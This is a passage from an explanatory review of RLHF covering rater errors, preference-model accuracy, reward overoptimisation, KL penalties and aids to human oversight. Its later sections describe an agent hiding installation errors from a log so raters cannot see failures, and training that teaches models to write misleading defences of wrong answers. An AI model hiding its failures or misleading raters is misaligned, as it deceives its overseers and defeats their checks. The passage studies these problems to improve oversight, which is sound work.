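Hesitant answers may lose approval partly because more of them are refusals. When Hosking and colleagues told models to sound unsure of the topic, the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and these models received the lowest quality ratings. A developer who wants a model to admit uncertainty therefore has to make sure it still answers the question.

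Whether preferred answers are safer depends largely on what raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF*, raters judged harm separately and harmful answers fell sharply, which suggests that people can recognise many harmful answers when they look for them. Raters asked only for a general preference aren't told to look for harm, and they can let an answer's helpfulness or pleasantness make up for some of it.

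The experiments on personal advice give the most direct evidence that a preferred answer can be the less safe one, at least for relationships. The person rating the answer enjoyed the support, but the other person in the conflict, who might have received an apology, had no say in the rating. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 widely used models on statements about harmful or dishonest acts, including forging a supervisor's signature. On average, 47% of the responses that took a clear position endorsed the act. This test measured only the models' responses, so it doesn't show whether users would have rated those endorsements highly.

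Average ratings can hide a loss of safety even if raters judge every answer correctly. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is dangerous and that raters always give dangerous answers 1 out of 5 instead of the 5 they would otherwise have given. An update makes every other answer slightly more pleasant, which raises its rating by 0.1 points, but makes dangerous answers ten times as common. The extra dangerous answers lower the average by only 0.036 points, so the overall rating still rises by about 0.06, and a developer who looks only at the average would release the update.

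### How visible quality is to the rater

Human preference tracks quality best when readers can easily see the difference. When Hosking and colleagues paired an ordinary output with one written for a different request, raters scored the mismatched output lower more than 97% of the time. Training on preferences can also improve less obvious qualities, as InstructGPT's gain on TruthfulQA showed. Most people can recognise some common falsehoods, even if they miss errors in a long, technical answer.

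| When a rater can see the quality | Example | How well preference tracks it |
|---|---|---|
| On a quick read | Whether an answer is on topic | Very well |
| On a close read by an expert | Depth of a legal analysis | Moderately for one expert and well for many, though length may explain much of it |
| Only after checking | Facts, or errors in a program | Poorly when the answer is written to convince |
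| Only later, or through its effect on others | Advice about a conflict | People may prefer the worse answer |

The same task can belong in different rows, depending on who judges it and when. A rater who only reads two answers about fixing a dripping tap may choose the more confident one, while a homeowner who has tried both knows which worked. But being able to check an answer isn't always enough. The student programmers could run the code they were judging, but their tests didn't catch the errors that remained.

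## What happens when a flawed preference model is optimised

Raters' mistakes reach the policy through the preference model, which adds mistakes of its own. It learns from a limited number of labels and then scores outputs nobody has judged. An error about a rare kind of output hardly matters while that kind stays rare. But if the preference model scores it too highly, training the policy to get higher scores makes it common.

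### Where the errors come from

Some errors come from **wrong labels**. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open preference model with 435 million parameters that had trained on Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 comparison pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness. It compared the model's scores on those pairs with those of an earlier version that had not trained on them. It also used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to judge the same pairs.

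| Preference model's agreement with the rater | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Only before training | 8% | 47% |
| Neither before nor after | 18% | 34% |

After training, the preference model still disagreed with the rater on 26% of the pairs, and on 8% training had made it worse. We can't conclude that a quarter of its scores were wrong, because many of the labels it disagreed with throughout may be mistaken or arbitrary. GPT-4 Turbo usually didn't support the rater on those pairs either, and the new raters in the study by de Langis and colleagues often disagreed with Anthropic's labels. The model must also have learned some bad labels among the pairs where it agreed with the rater.

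Preference models also reward superficial features. Revel and colleagues estimated how much each of 19 features added to a score when the others stayed the same. After training, harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text, as the developers intended. Eloquent text scored 0.81 points higher, down from 1.40 before training. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 0.81-point lead means that the more eloquent of two otherwise equal answers should win 69% of comparisons. Rewriting answers in a more positive tone often made the model's scores match the raters' choices less well.

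A feature that predicts human preference well in the training data can predict it poorly in unfamiliar outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a preference model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. A policy can then write answers far longer than any the raters saw, past the point where extra length helps. The researchers had seen policies do this even when people would have preferred a short answer.

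The last source of error is a **wrong theory of what a choice reveals**. When people compare two clips of an agent's behaviour, the standard formula assumes that they add up the rewards in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best the agent could have done, which is called its regret. Suppose the agent loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard formula predicts that people will split evenly. But most people would prefer the first clip, which has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to get back.

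If people choose by regret and the developer assumes they choose by reward, the preference model learns how much worse each action is than the best one, and training uses that number as the reward. Knox and colleagues tested this in small simulated grid worlds with artificial preferences. They found the mistake "not particularly harmful" as long as the developer dealt with the fact that comparisons don't fix the zero point of the scores. If good actions score slightly above zero, the agent can collect points forever by looping instead of finishing. If they score slightly below, it may end the task early to stop losing points. The researchers reduced this problem by including steps from after the end of the task in the clips being compared.

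The usual training for language models treats each reply as a complete task, so both theories lead to the same policy. The choice of theory could matter more when a developer rewards a model for a whole conversation or a long series of actions.

### How accurate preference models are

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested preference models on 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished requests from real users. In five of the six parts, the model scores four answers, only one of which is right, and passes if it scores that one highest. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model in the results, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1%.

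| Part | What separates the right answer from the others | Skywork's score |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | It answers the question that the user asked | 98.4% |
| Safety | It complies or refuses as it should | 96.7% |
| Factuality | It has no factual errors | 84.6% |
| Ties | Several answers are right, and all should score above the wrong ones | 81.2% |
| Mathematics | Its solution is correct | 77.6% |
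| Precise instructions | It obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% |

The model did best on qualities that a reader can see quickly and worst on those that take careful checking, much as human raters do. However, the benchmark's right answers came from methods such as programs, votes between models and manual review, so the scores don't measure how often a preference model would agree with a person.

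Accuracy is lower when the right answer depends on the user. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, did not exceed 76% in any of the three subject areas. Larger models were not reliably better. A 20-billion-parameter preference model did worse in all three than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists other recent benchmarks, including one for long documents that tests whether answer length or the position of an error affects the score.

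Preference models match human ratings less closely when raters disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests with no single right answer, such as one for a metaphor about time. They compared the average of 25 human ratings for each answer with scores from six leading preference models. The match was substantially weaker for answers on which raters disagreed, and also for answers of similar quality.

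We should expect some of this drop from any scorer, because nearly equal answers are harder to rank and an average of widely scattered ratings is less precise. But small errors between equally good answers can have a large effect in training. If people like two metaphors equally but the preference model scores one 0.5 higher, training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the policy choosing that metaphor over the other by about 148.

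### Why accuracy is a poor guide to training

An accuracy test measures a preference model's errors only on the outputs in the test, but training changes which outputs the policy writes. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the model score it above every output without the flaw, and the model ranks all other pairs correctly. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include a flawed output, so the model is right at least 99.8% of the time. A developer then uses best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n outputs to a prompt and the one the preference model scores highest is kept. With n at 1,000, the developer keeps a flawed output 63% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the outputs has the flaw.

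Reinforcement learning can go further and produce a policy that writes only flawed outputs. If these make up a share p of what the reference model writes, the policy's KL divergence from that model can be as low as −log p, which is 6.9 when p is one in 1,000. With β at 0.1, the KL penalty is only 0.69, so the policy gains if the flawed outputs score even one point above the rest. A preference model with very low test error can therefore lead to a policy with very high regret, meaning its outputs are far worse than the best it could have written. This argument assumes that the test outputs come from the reference model and that training can find the flawed ones and make them more common.

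The experiments by Malik and colleagues fit this pattern. They had 113 preference models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The models' scores on their benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. Choosing among 16 answers rarely turns up anything extreme, so a model's average accuracy is a fair guide to how well it will choose.

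In tests with 17 preference models, the benchmark score was a much poorer guide to the results of reinforcement learning. Models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest scorers improved the policy little or not at all, because they came from a different base model than the policy. Training a preference model on prompts unlike those used to train the policy also hurt the results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier found that, among the top preference models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench led to worse results after RLHF.

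Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. A preference model that puts a good answer 0.1 points above a bad one is just as accurate as one that puts it 1 point above. With β at 0.1, the first multiplies the odds of the good answer by 2.7 and the second by about 22,000. Malik and colleagues point to work showing that the variance of a preference model's scores affects how useful it is in RLHF.

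### How quality rises and then falls

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of outputs at many stages of training, and having people judge them all would be very expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter preference model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" model, treating its scores as the true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always choosing the one it scored higher. They used 90,000 of these labels to train "proxy" preference models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected outputs that scored well on a proxy, or trained a model to produce them, and tracked the gold score.

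As optimisation continued, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the following formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In these formulas, α measures how quickly quality improves at first, and β measures how strongly overoptimisation sets in. Both values differ between the two methods, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 outputs, and return to its starting level at d = 5.

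The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Overoptimisation was therefore predictable, at least in this setting. Larger proxies reached higher gold scores and held up better under optimisation. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. Using four times as many labels produced a clear improvement, but training four times on the same labels made no difference.

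More surprisingly, a policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy gained less because it started with a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. It was also surprising that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to make the same progress, so the same divergence can mean very different amounts of optimisation. At equal proxy scores, the two methods had much more similar gold scores, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

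Random error in the proxy would explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. If true quality and the proxy's error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the share of any rise in the proxy score that reflects real quality is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the rise is real and half comes from picking outputs that the proxy happened to overrate. But under these assumptions, more optimisation never lowers quality. Since the gold score did fall, Gao and colleagues infer that another kind of error also contributed. They think the main cause was that the policy moved to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data.

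In this experiment, the gold model counts as correct by definition. When a developer trains on people's labels, the policy can exploit both the preference model's errors in predicting those labels and the labels' failure to reflect what people really want. The experiment measured only the first kind of error, so its curves probably understate the problem. Gao and colleagues also warn that the proxies and the gold model may make some of the same errors.

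### How far more labels help

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Suppose the true scores of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons, and a share p of the responses in them is relevant to any given prompt. If the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most K, its average gain in true quality is at most

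$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The square root comes from the way the best of many draws improves as the number of draws grows. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. This also helps to explain why reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in RLHF experiments, which the Bayesian account had left open.

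With 300,000 comparisons and p at 0.001, the logarithm in the formula is 6.4. The limit on the gain is then 3.6 standard deviations, and increasing the policy's divergence from the reference model beyond 6.4 can't raise it. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit by only 5% and justifies about 0.7 more divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they chose the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score in best-of-n sampling. With the smallest proxies, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak score, compared with 57.1% for a curve based on M itself.

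The test is good evidence that the returns to more labels shrink quickly. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because a curve based on log M without the square root fit almost as well for the smallest proxy, explaining 99.0%. The square root improved the fit more clearly for the larger proxies. With noisy labels, about a third of which contradicted the gold model, the fit was slightly worse but still good.

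The study used no human labels, and the researchers trained no policies. They reweighted or selected from responses the reference model had already written, which leaves out the strange outputs a policy can learn to write during training. Their theory also assumes an ideal preference model, whose score for each response is the best estimate possible from the labels. With such a model, gains level off but quality never falls. To explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured, we still need errors that grow as the policy moves away from familiar outputs.

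### When a KL penalty is not enough

The KL penalty limits how much more common training can make a rare output, so how well it works depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size increases.

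For example, suppose the preference model's errors are independent of true quality, and the chance of an error larger than t points is 1/t². One output in 100 million then has an error of more than 10,000 points. A policy could copy the reference model 99.9% of the time and write these outputs the other 0.1% of the time. Its average score would rise by at least 10 points with no improvement in true quality, but its KL divergence would be only about 0.01. With β at 0.1, the penalty would be 0.001 points. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, the same mix of outputs would have a divergence of about 50,000, and the penalty would far outweigh the gain.

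Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, weakening the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. The proof assumes that quality has no upper limit, and it describes the best possible policy, not one that real training would find. The researchers measured the tails of existing preference models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ because heavy tails are common in the real world.

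Light tails didn't prevent overoptimisation in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Adding a KL penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, as ending training early would, but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. It also widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

The penalty also relies on the reference model, which only predicts what people would write. Suppose a request is unlike anything in the reference model's training data, and the model gives a 1% chance to an answer that no competent person would write, because the data was too limited to rule it out. A policy that always gives that answer has a divergence of 4.6 from the reference model, which is a penalty of only 0.46 points with β at 0.1. Its divergence from competent people would be infinite. Staying close to the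 reference model is therefore least reliable in new situations, where the preference model is also likely to be wrong. A reference model that correctly gave zero probability to answers people would never write would not have this weakness.

### Three uses of the same flawed judgment

A simple example shows how reward, conditioning and constraint handle one kind of error. Suppose the reference model's answers to a question are 90% ordinary, 9% good and 1% persuasive but wrong. Raters approve of the ordinary answers 30% of the time, the good ones 70% and the wrong ones 90%. The preference model has learned these rates exactly, so the only error is the raters'. In reward training, the score is the logarithm of the approval rate, and the policy fully optimises its objective.

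| Use of the judgment | Ordinary | Good | Wrong | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 34% |
| Conditioning on one approval | 79% | 18% | 2.6% | 39% |
| Reward, β = 0.2 | 9% | 65% | 25% | 71% |
| Reward, β = 0.1 | 0.1% | 42% | 58% | 82% |
| Reward, no KL penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Constraint, approval of at least 0.6 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 72% |
| Constraint, approval of at least 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% |

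Conditioning produces few wrong answers but leaves most answers ordinary. As the KL penalty gets weaker, reward training first replaces ordinary answers with good ones and then replaces good answers with wrong ones. The share of good answers is highest when β is about 0.2. The decline after that point can't be detected from average approval, which keeps rising to 90%.

With a threshold of 0.6, the constraint gets about the same approval as reward training with β at 0.2, but with less than half as many wrong answers, because it gives the wrong answers no credit for being more popular than the good ones. This result depends on the threshold the developer chooses, and at 0.8 the constraint does as badly as maximising approval without any penalty. No threshold can remove the wrong answers and keep the good ones, since more raters approve of the wrong ones.

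These results depend on two features of the example. The first is that raters prefer the wrong answers. If raters approved of the wrong answers only 50% of the time, reward training with β at 0.1 would give good answers 99% of the time, while conditioning would still give ordinary answers 80% of the time. The constraint at 0.6 would give only good answers. Strong optimisation is therefore the better choice if raters rank the best answers correctly, even if they often approve of worse ones.

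The second feature is how often the reference model writes the wrong answers. If it wrote them once in 10,000 answers instead of once in 100, reward training with β at 0.1 would produce them only 1.4% of the time, and 98% of its answers would be good. Without the penalty, every answer would still be wrong. The KL penalty can therefore protect against errors that are rare in the reference model, but a developer usually doesn't know how rare they are.

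### Fresh labels, ensembles and early stopping

The most direct remedy is to collect **fresh labels**. As the policy changes, raters judge its new outputs and the developer retrains the preference model on them. If the policy has started writing overlong answers, raters can now mark them down. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If the developer divides the same total movement d into k rounds, with new labels for each, the final gold score rises by

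$$\beta\, d \log k$$

With invented values of 1 for α, 0.25 for β and 10 for d, the gold score would be 4.2 with a single preference model and 7.7 with four rounds of labels. This prediction assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round can be added together. Even if both assumptions hold, fresh labels would not remove the ordinary random error that makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score.

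Malik and colleagues got poor results from mismatched preference models, which indirectly supports the same remedy. Their results suggest that a preference model should suit the policy it will score, and they recommend copying the recipe of a leading preference model instead of using the finished model. But they did not measure what happens when a developer updates the labels during training.

**Ensembles** can detect errors without more labels. The developer trains several preference models that differ in their random starting points or data, and gives an output a high score only if all or most of them do. If each of five models has a 10% chance of overrating a bad output, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five overrate it is 1 in 100,000. If they learned the error from the same labels, all five will make it and the ensemble won't help. Aouad and colleagues cite studies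 in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation, but according to the title of one, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

**Early stopping** ends training before quality falls. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, stopping at the peak of the gold score would have kept the whole gain, and no KL penalty they tried did better. Their curves are also regular enough to suggest that a developer could measure quality early in training and predict where it will peak. Capping the score, as in the constrained methods described earlier, is another way to stop at that point.

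All of these estimates of the peak need a better measure of quality than the preference model. Human evaluation can provide one if people can tell that the new outputs are worse, as with overlong answers. It fails for the persuasive wrong answers, where approval rises throughout. It also fails on the reading task in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, where judges approved more answers after training although hardly any more were correct. Fresh labels from those judges would have rewarded the misleading answers again, and an ensemble trained on those labels would have scored them highly too.

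## Whether human judgment can be made reliable enough

Fresh labels and ensembles can't correct a mistake that every rater makes, so a developer who wants to keep rewarding human judgments has to help people judge better. In the earlier example of persuasive wrong answers, if fewer raters were persuaded, the same reward training would produce almost only good answers instead of mostly wrong ones. But if raters keep approving such answers, the developer has to limit the damage from unnoticed errors with, for example, a heavier KL penalty or a cap on the score.

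### Why judging gets harder as models improve

A rater often sees only part of what a system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes how training on such judgments can teach a model to hide its errors or to put effort into showing the rater how well it is doing. In one example, an agent installs software and the rater reads only the log. The agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log, so the rater can't tell from an empty log whether the installation succeeded or the agent hid a failure.

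In an invented example, a successful installation is worth 1 to the user and a failed one −1, and the time spent reading a detailed report of every step subtracts 0.1. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure.

| What the agent did | True value | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, with an empty log | 1 | 0.8 |
| Succeeded, with a detailed report | 0.9 | 0.9 |
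| Failed, with the error in the log | −1 | −1 |
| Failed and hid the error | −1 | 0.8 |

Training on the rater's estimates favours hiding the error after a failure and writing the unnecessary report after a success. If the rater suspects that half of empty logs hide a failure, the gain from hiding an error falls from 1.8 points to 1, but the gain from the unnecessary report rises from 0.1 to 0.9. To remove both incentives, the rater has to check the installation itself.

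Longer tasks leave less time for such checks. A rater with ten minutes to judge work that would take an expert eight hours has about 2% of the time needed to redo it. Judging work is often easier than producing it, but much of that advantage disappears if an error could be in any of several hundred steps.

Models have also become better at changing people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After coaching that let them practise against the AI, the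 debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. This suggests that its advantage came from supplying more information, faster. The experiment did not test human feedback directly, because the policy questions had no right answers and nobody was checking an AI's work. But a rater who reads a long defence of a wrong answer may be under similar pressure, and Wen and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to write such defences.

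### Experts, practice and sources

Expert raters know which errors to look for, and the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* ranked documents well when the researchers pooled their choices. Practice can also make ordinary raters more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, when the same pool of raters had more experience. Majority voting in the first round raised accuracy less, to 80.6%. Some of the improvement between rounds may have come from weaker raters dropping out.

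Giving raters more time is a less dependable way to improve their judgment. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was dangerous. Taking substantially longer did not consistently make raters more accurate, and extra time is of little use to someone who has no way to check the answer.

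Jain and colleagues tested what happens when raters can check a sentence against an AI fact-checker's work. The fact-checker they built splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. They then showed separate groups of raters different parts of its work on the sentences where its confidence was lowest.

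Search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, helped most. When the AI's unseen verdict was correct, raters with the quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was correct, but made raters significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Overall, there was no significant gain.

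By the later round, when raters had more practice, even the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw all the assistance, including the verdict and the confidence figure, did worse than those who saw none. A developer therefore can't assume that assistance that helped in one test will keep helping as raters improve.

### Rubrics and smaller questions

A rubric replaces one overall judgment with several narrower ones. This can raise agreement, as it did when *Safe RLHF* collected separate judgments of helpfulness and safety. But raters can't use a rubric to record a fault that its author didn't foresee. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* also identified the better document less often with a rubric than by simple comparison.

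An AI model can also write the smaller questions. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split a problem into parts and answer each one. People answered the parts it was unsure about, and the model combined everything into a final answer. On the problems where the model had been least confident, this raised human accuracy by 25 points for questions about long texts, 18 points for very hard exam questions and 10 points for factual searches. Each gain was measured on about 30 problems or fewer, so its exact size is uncertain.

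The method did not improve results on any of the three tests of detecting deception. Xu and colleagues think the model broke the task into smaller questions about the conversation's topic, not about whether the AI in it was being deceptive. Answering those questions correctly would not help a rater detect deception.

### Suggested answers, critiques and debate

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help on their safety questions. In one, raters saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini split each question into parts, as in the earlier study, and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table shows the accuracy of the most common answer among three raters.

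| Questions | Help | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Three suggested answers | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All | Smaller questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Those the model got wrong | Three suggested answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Those the model got wrong | Smaller questions | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Raters with help corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Their overall accuracy hardly changed because they were right more often where the model was right, but this is less useful for oversight because the model didn't need correcting there. Raters often missed the right answer even when they were shown it. On questions about lying, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was correct, raters who chose from the list picked the correct one only 11% of the time.

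The effects also varied between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy on questions about bias and fairness by more than 30 points. On a set of factual questions, suggested answers lowered accuracy by 26 points, perhaps because the model that wrote them couldn't search the web. Raters recognised 89.7% of detailed, dangerous plans by AI agents without help, and 81.2% or 84.9% with it, depending on the kind of help. Shi and colleagues treat these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the effects.

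In earlier results from Xu and colleagues, seeing a model's answers helped raters mostly by leading them to accept its correct ones. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, seeing its two likeliest answers raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Raters gained 17.4 points where the model was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

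A **critique** could avoid this by pointing to a specific fault that the rater can check. Confirming that line 40 of a program divides by zero takes less work than finding the error. But the rater may assume that anything the critic didn't flag is correct, and a critic that reports more faults may also invent more. According to Jain and colleagues, OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, found errors better than individual people did, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

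In a **debate**, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each model is meant to expose the other's errors, so that the person needs to judge only the points in dispute. Jain and colleagues tried a simple version in which raters read one argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was not. The raters neither became more accurate nor relied too heavily on the AI, possibly because they ignored it. They had twice as much text to read as with any other form of help, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides. This was therefore a weak test of debate, but Jain and colleagues also report that earlier studies found a benefit only when the debaters knew something the judge didn't.

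### AI judges

A developer can also replace most of the raters. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, people write a list of principles and an AI model uses them to judge outputs. One judge applying the same list can be more consistent than a crowd, and AI judges can also be more accurate. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, much more often than the raters' first-round majority vote. On Xu and colleagues' broader set of questions, GPT-5-mini beat the majority answer of untrained people by 19 points. But none of these studies tested whether written principles make a judge more accurate, and somebody still has to choose the principles and check that the judge applies them properly.

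An AI judge may also share blind spots with the model it is judging. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly judges' errors coincided, on a scale where 1 means that two judges get exactly the same questions wrong. Sonnet and Gemini scored 0.60, while people and a model scored 0.41. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions, so a developer who could always tell which of them to believe would raise accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%.

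Developers can't yet reliably tell when to trust an AI's verdict and when to ask people. The usual method accepts the AI's verdict when the AI is confident and asks people otherwise. Jain and colleagues reached 89.3% accuracy this way, and 91.3% when the raters also had the quotations. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks and methods. On average, even the best rule for each combination did slightly worse than the AI alone or people alone, whichever was better.

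The fact-checking success also calls for some caution, because Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, and some of the raters behind the 91.3% had practised in earlier rounds. The combined system used people's verdicts only on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. Based on the published accuracy figures, the AI made about 236 errors in total, and about 125 of them were on the other sentences, where the system kept the AI's verdict and people could not correct it.

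### Agreement without accuracy

Assistance can make raters agree more while making their combined judgment worse. Suppose five raters are each right 75% of the time and make mistakes independently. Any two of them agree 62.5% of the time, and the majority is right 90% of the time. If all five start copying an assistant that is also right 75% of the time, they will always agree, but the majority will be right only 75% of the time. A developer who measured only agreement would think the labels had improved.

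| Remedy | Likely effect on agreement | Effect on validity | Who takes over part of the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised or expert raters | Higher on facts, less so on taste | Higher | Nobody |
| Sources without a verdict | Uncertain | Higher for unpractised raters | Whoever selects the sources |
| Rubrics and smaller questions | Higher | Depends on the questions | The author of the questions |
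| Suggested answers or verdicts | Higher | Higher only where the AI is right | The AI assistant |
| Debate | Uncertain | No gain in the 2025 test | The debaters, in part |
| AI judges with written principles | Higher | Higher on some factual tasks | The AI judge and the authors of the principles |

### Working out what the rater believed

A developer can also try to interpret human judgments better rather than improve them. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. Training on that approval teaches the robot to put its hand in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what the rater thought had happened. If the developer knows that these people believed the hand was holding the ball, the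 developer can conclude that they value grasping and reward grasping instead.

In their theory, a rater's score adds up the features that the rater believes are present, each multiplied by how much the rater values it:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i (\text{believed strength of feature } i) \times (\text{value of feature } i)$$

The output's true value comes from applying the same values to the actual strength of each feature. For example, suppose a rater gives a score of 4 to a program that works but has a security hole.

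| What the developer assumes | What the score of 4 implies |
|---|---|
| The rater saw the hole | A working program with a hole is worth 4 |
| The rater missed the hole | A working program without a hole is worth 4, and the value of the hole is unknown |

Now suppose the rater missed the hole, but notices a similar one in a second working program and gives that program −1. The rater must therefore value a hole at −5, so the first program, which they scored 4, is also worth −1 to them. The developer can correct the first label without asking the rater again. But if the rater never notices a hole in any program, the developer can't learn from any number of labels whether the rater minds holes, and a preference model that rewards security holes would fit the scores as well as one that penalizes them.

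Lang and Forré prove a more general version of this. The developer can recover the rater's values if the features of every possible output can be built by adding and subtracting the combinations of features that the rater believed they saw. The developer needs only a model flexible enough to include the rater's beliefs, not an exact model of them. They suggest building this model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but have not tested this.

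The method also depends on knowing what the rater overlooked. If someone has already found the security hole, it may be simpler to show it to the rater and ask for a new score. Modelling beliefs would be more useful if an AI could do it for millions of labels, but then the developer has to trust that AI. If the AI wrongly treats a fault as missed when the rater had seen and accepted it, it will override a real preference.

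### Who has the last word on human values

People may seem to need less help judging what they value. In a post about the research at Google DeepMind, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues call humans "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human values. They expect AI systems to get good at predicting what people want, but probably not in completely new situations unless developers keep consulting people.

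A commenter, whom Bridgers addresses as Charlie, objected that people's answers don't give direct access to their values. People answer differently in different contexts, and sometimes disagree with their earlier answers when asked about them. Charlie also expected AI to become capable enough to predict human behaviour in new situations.

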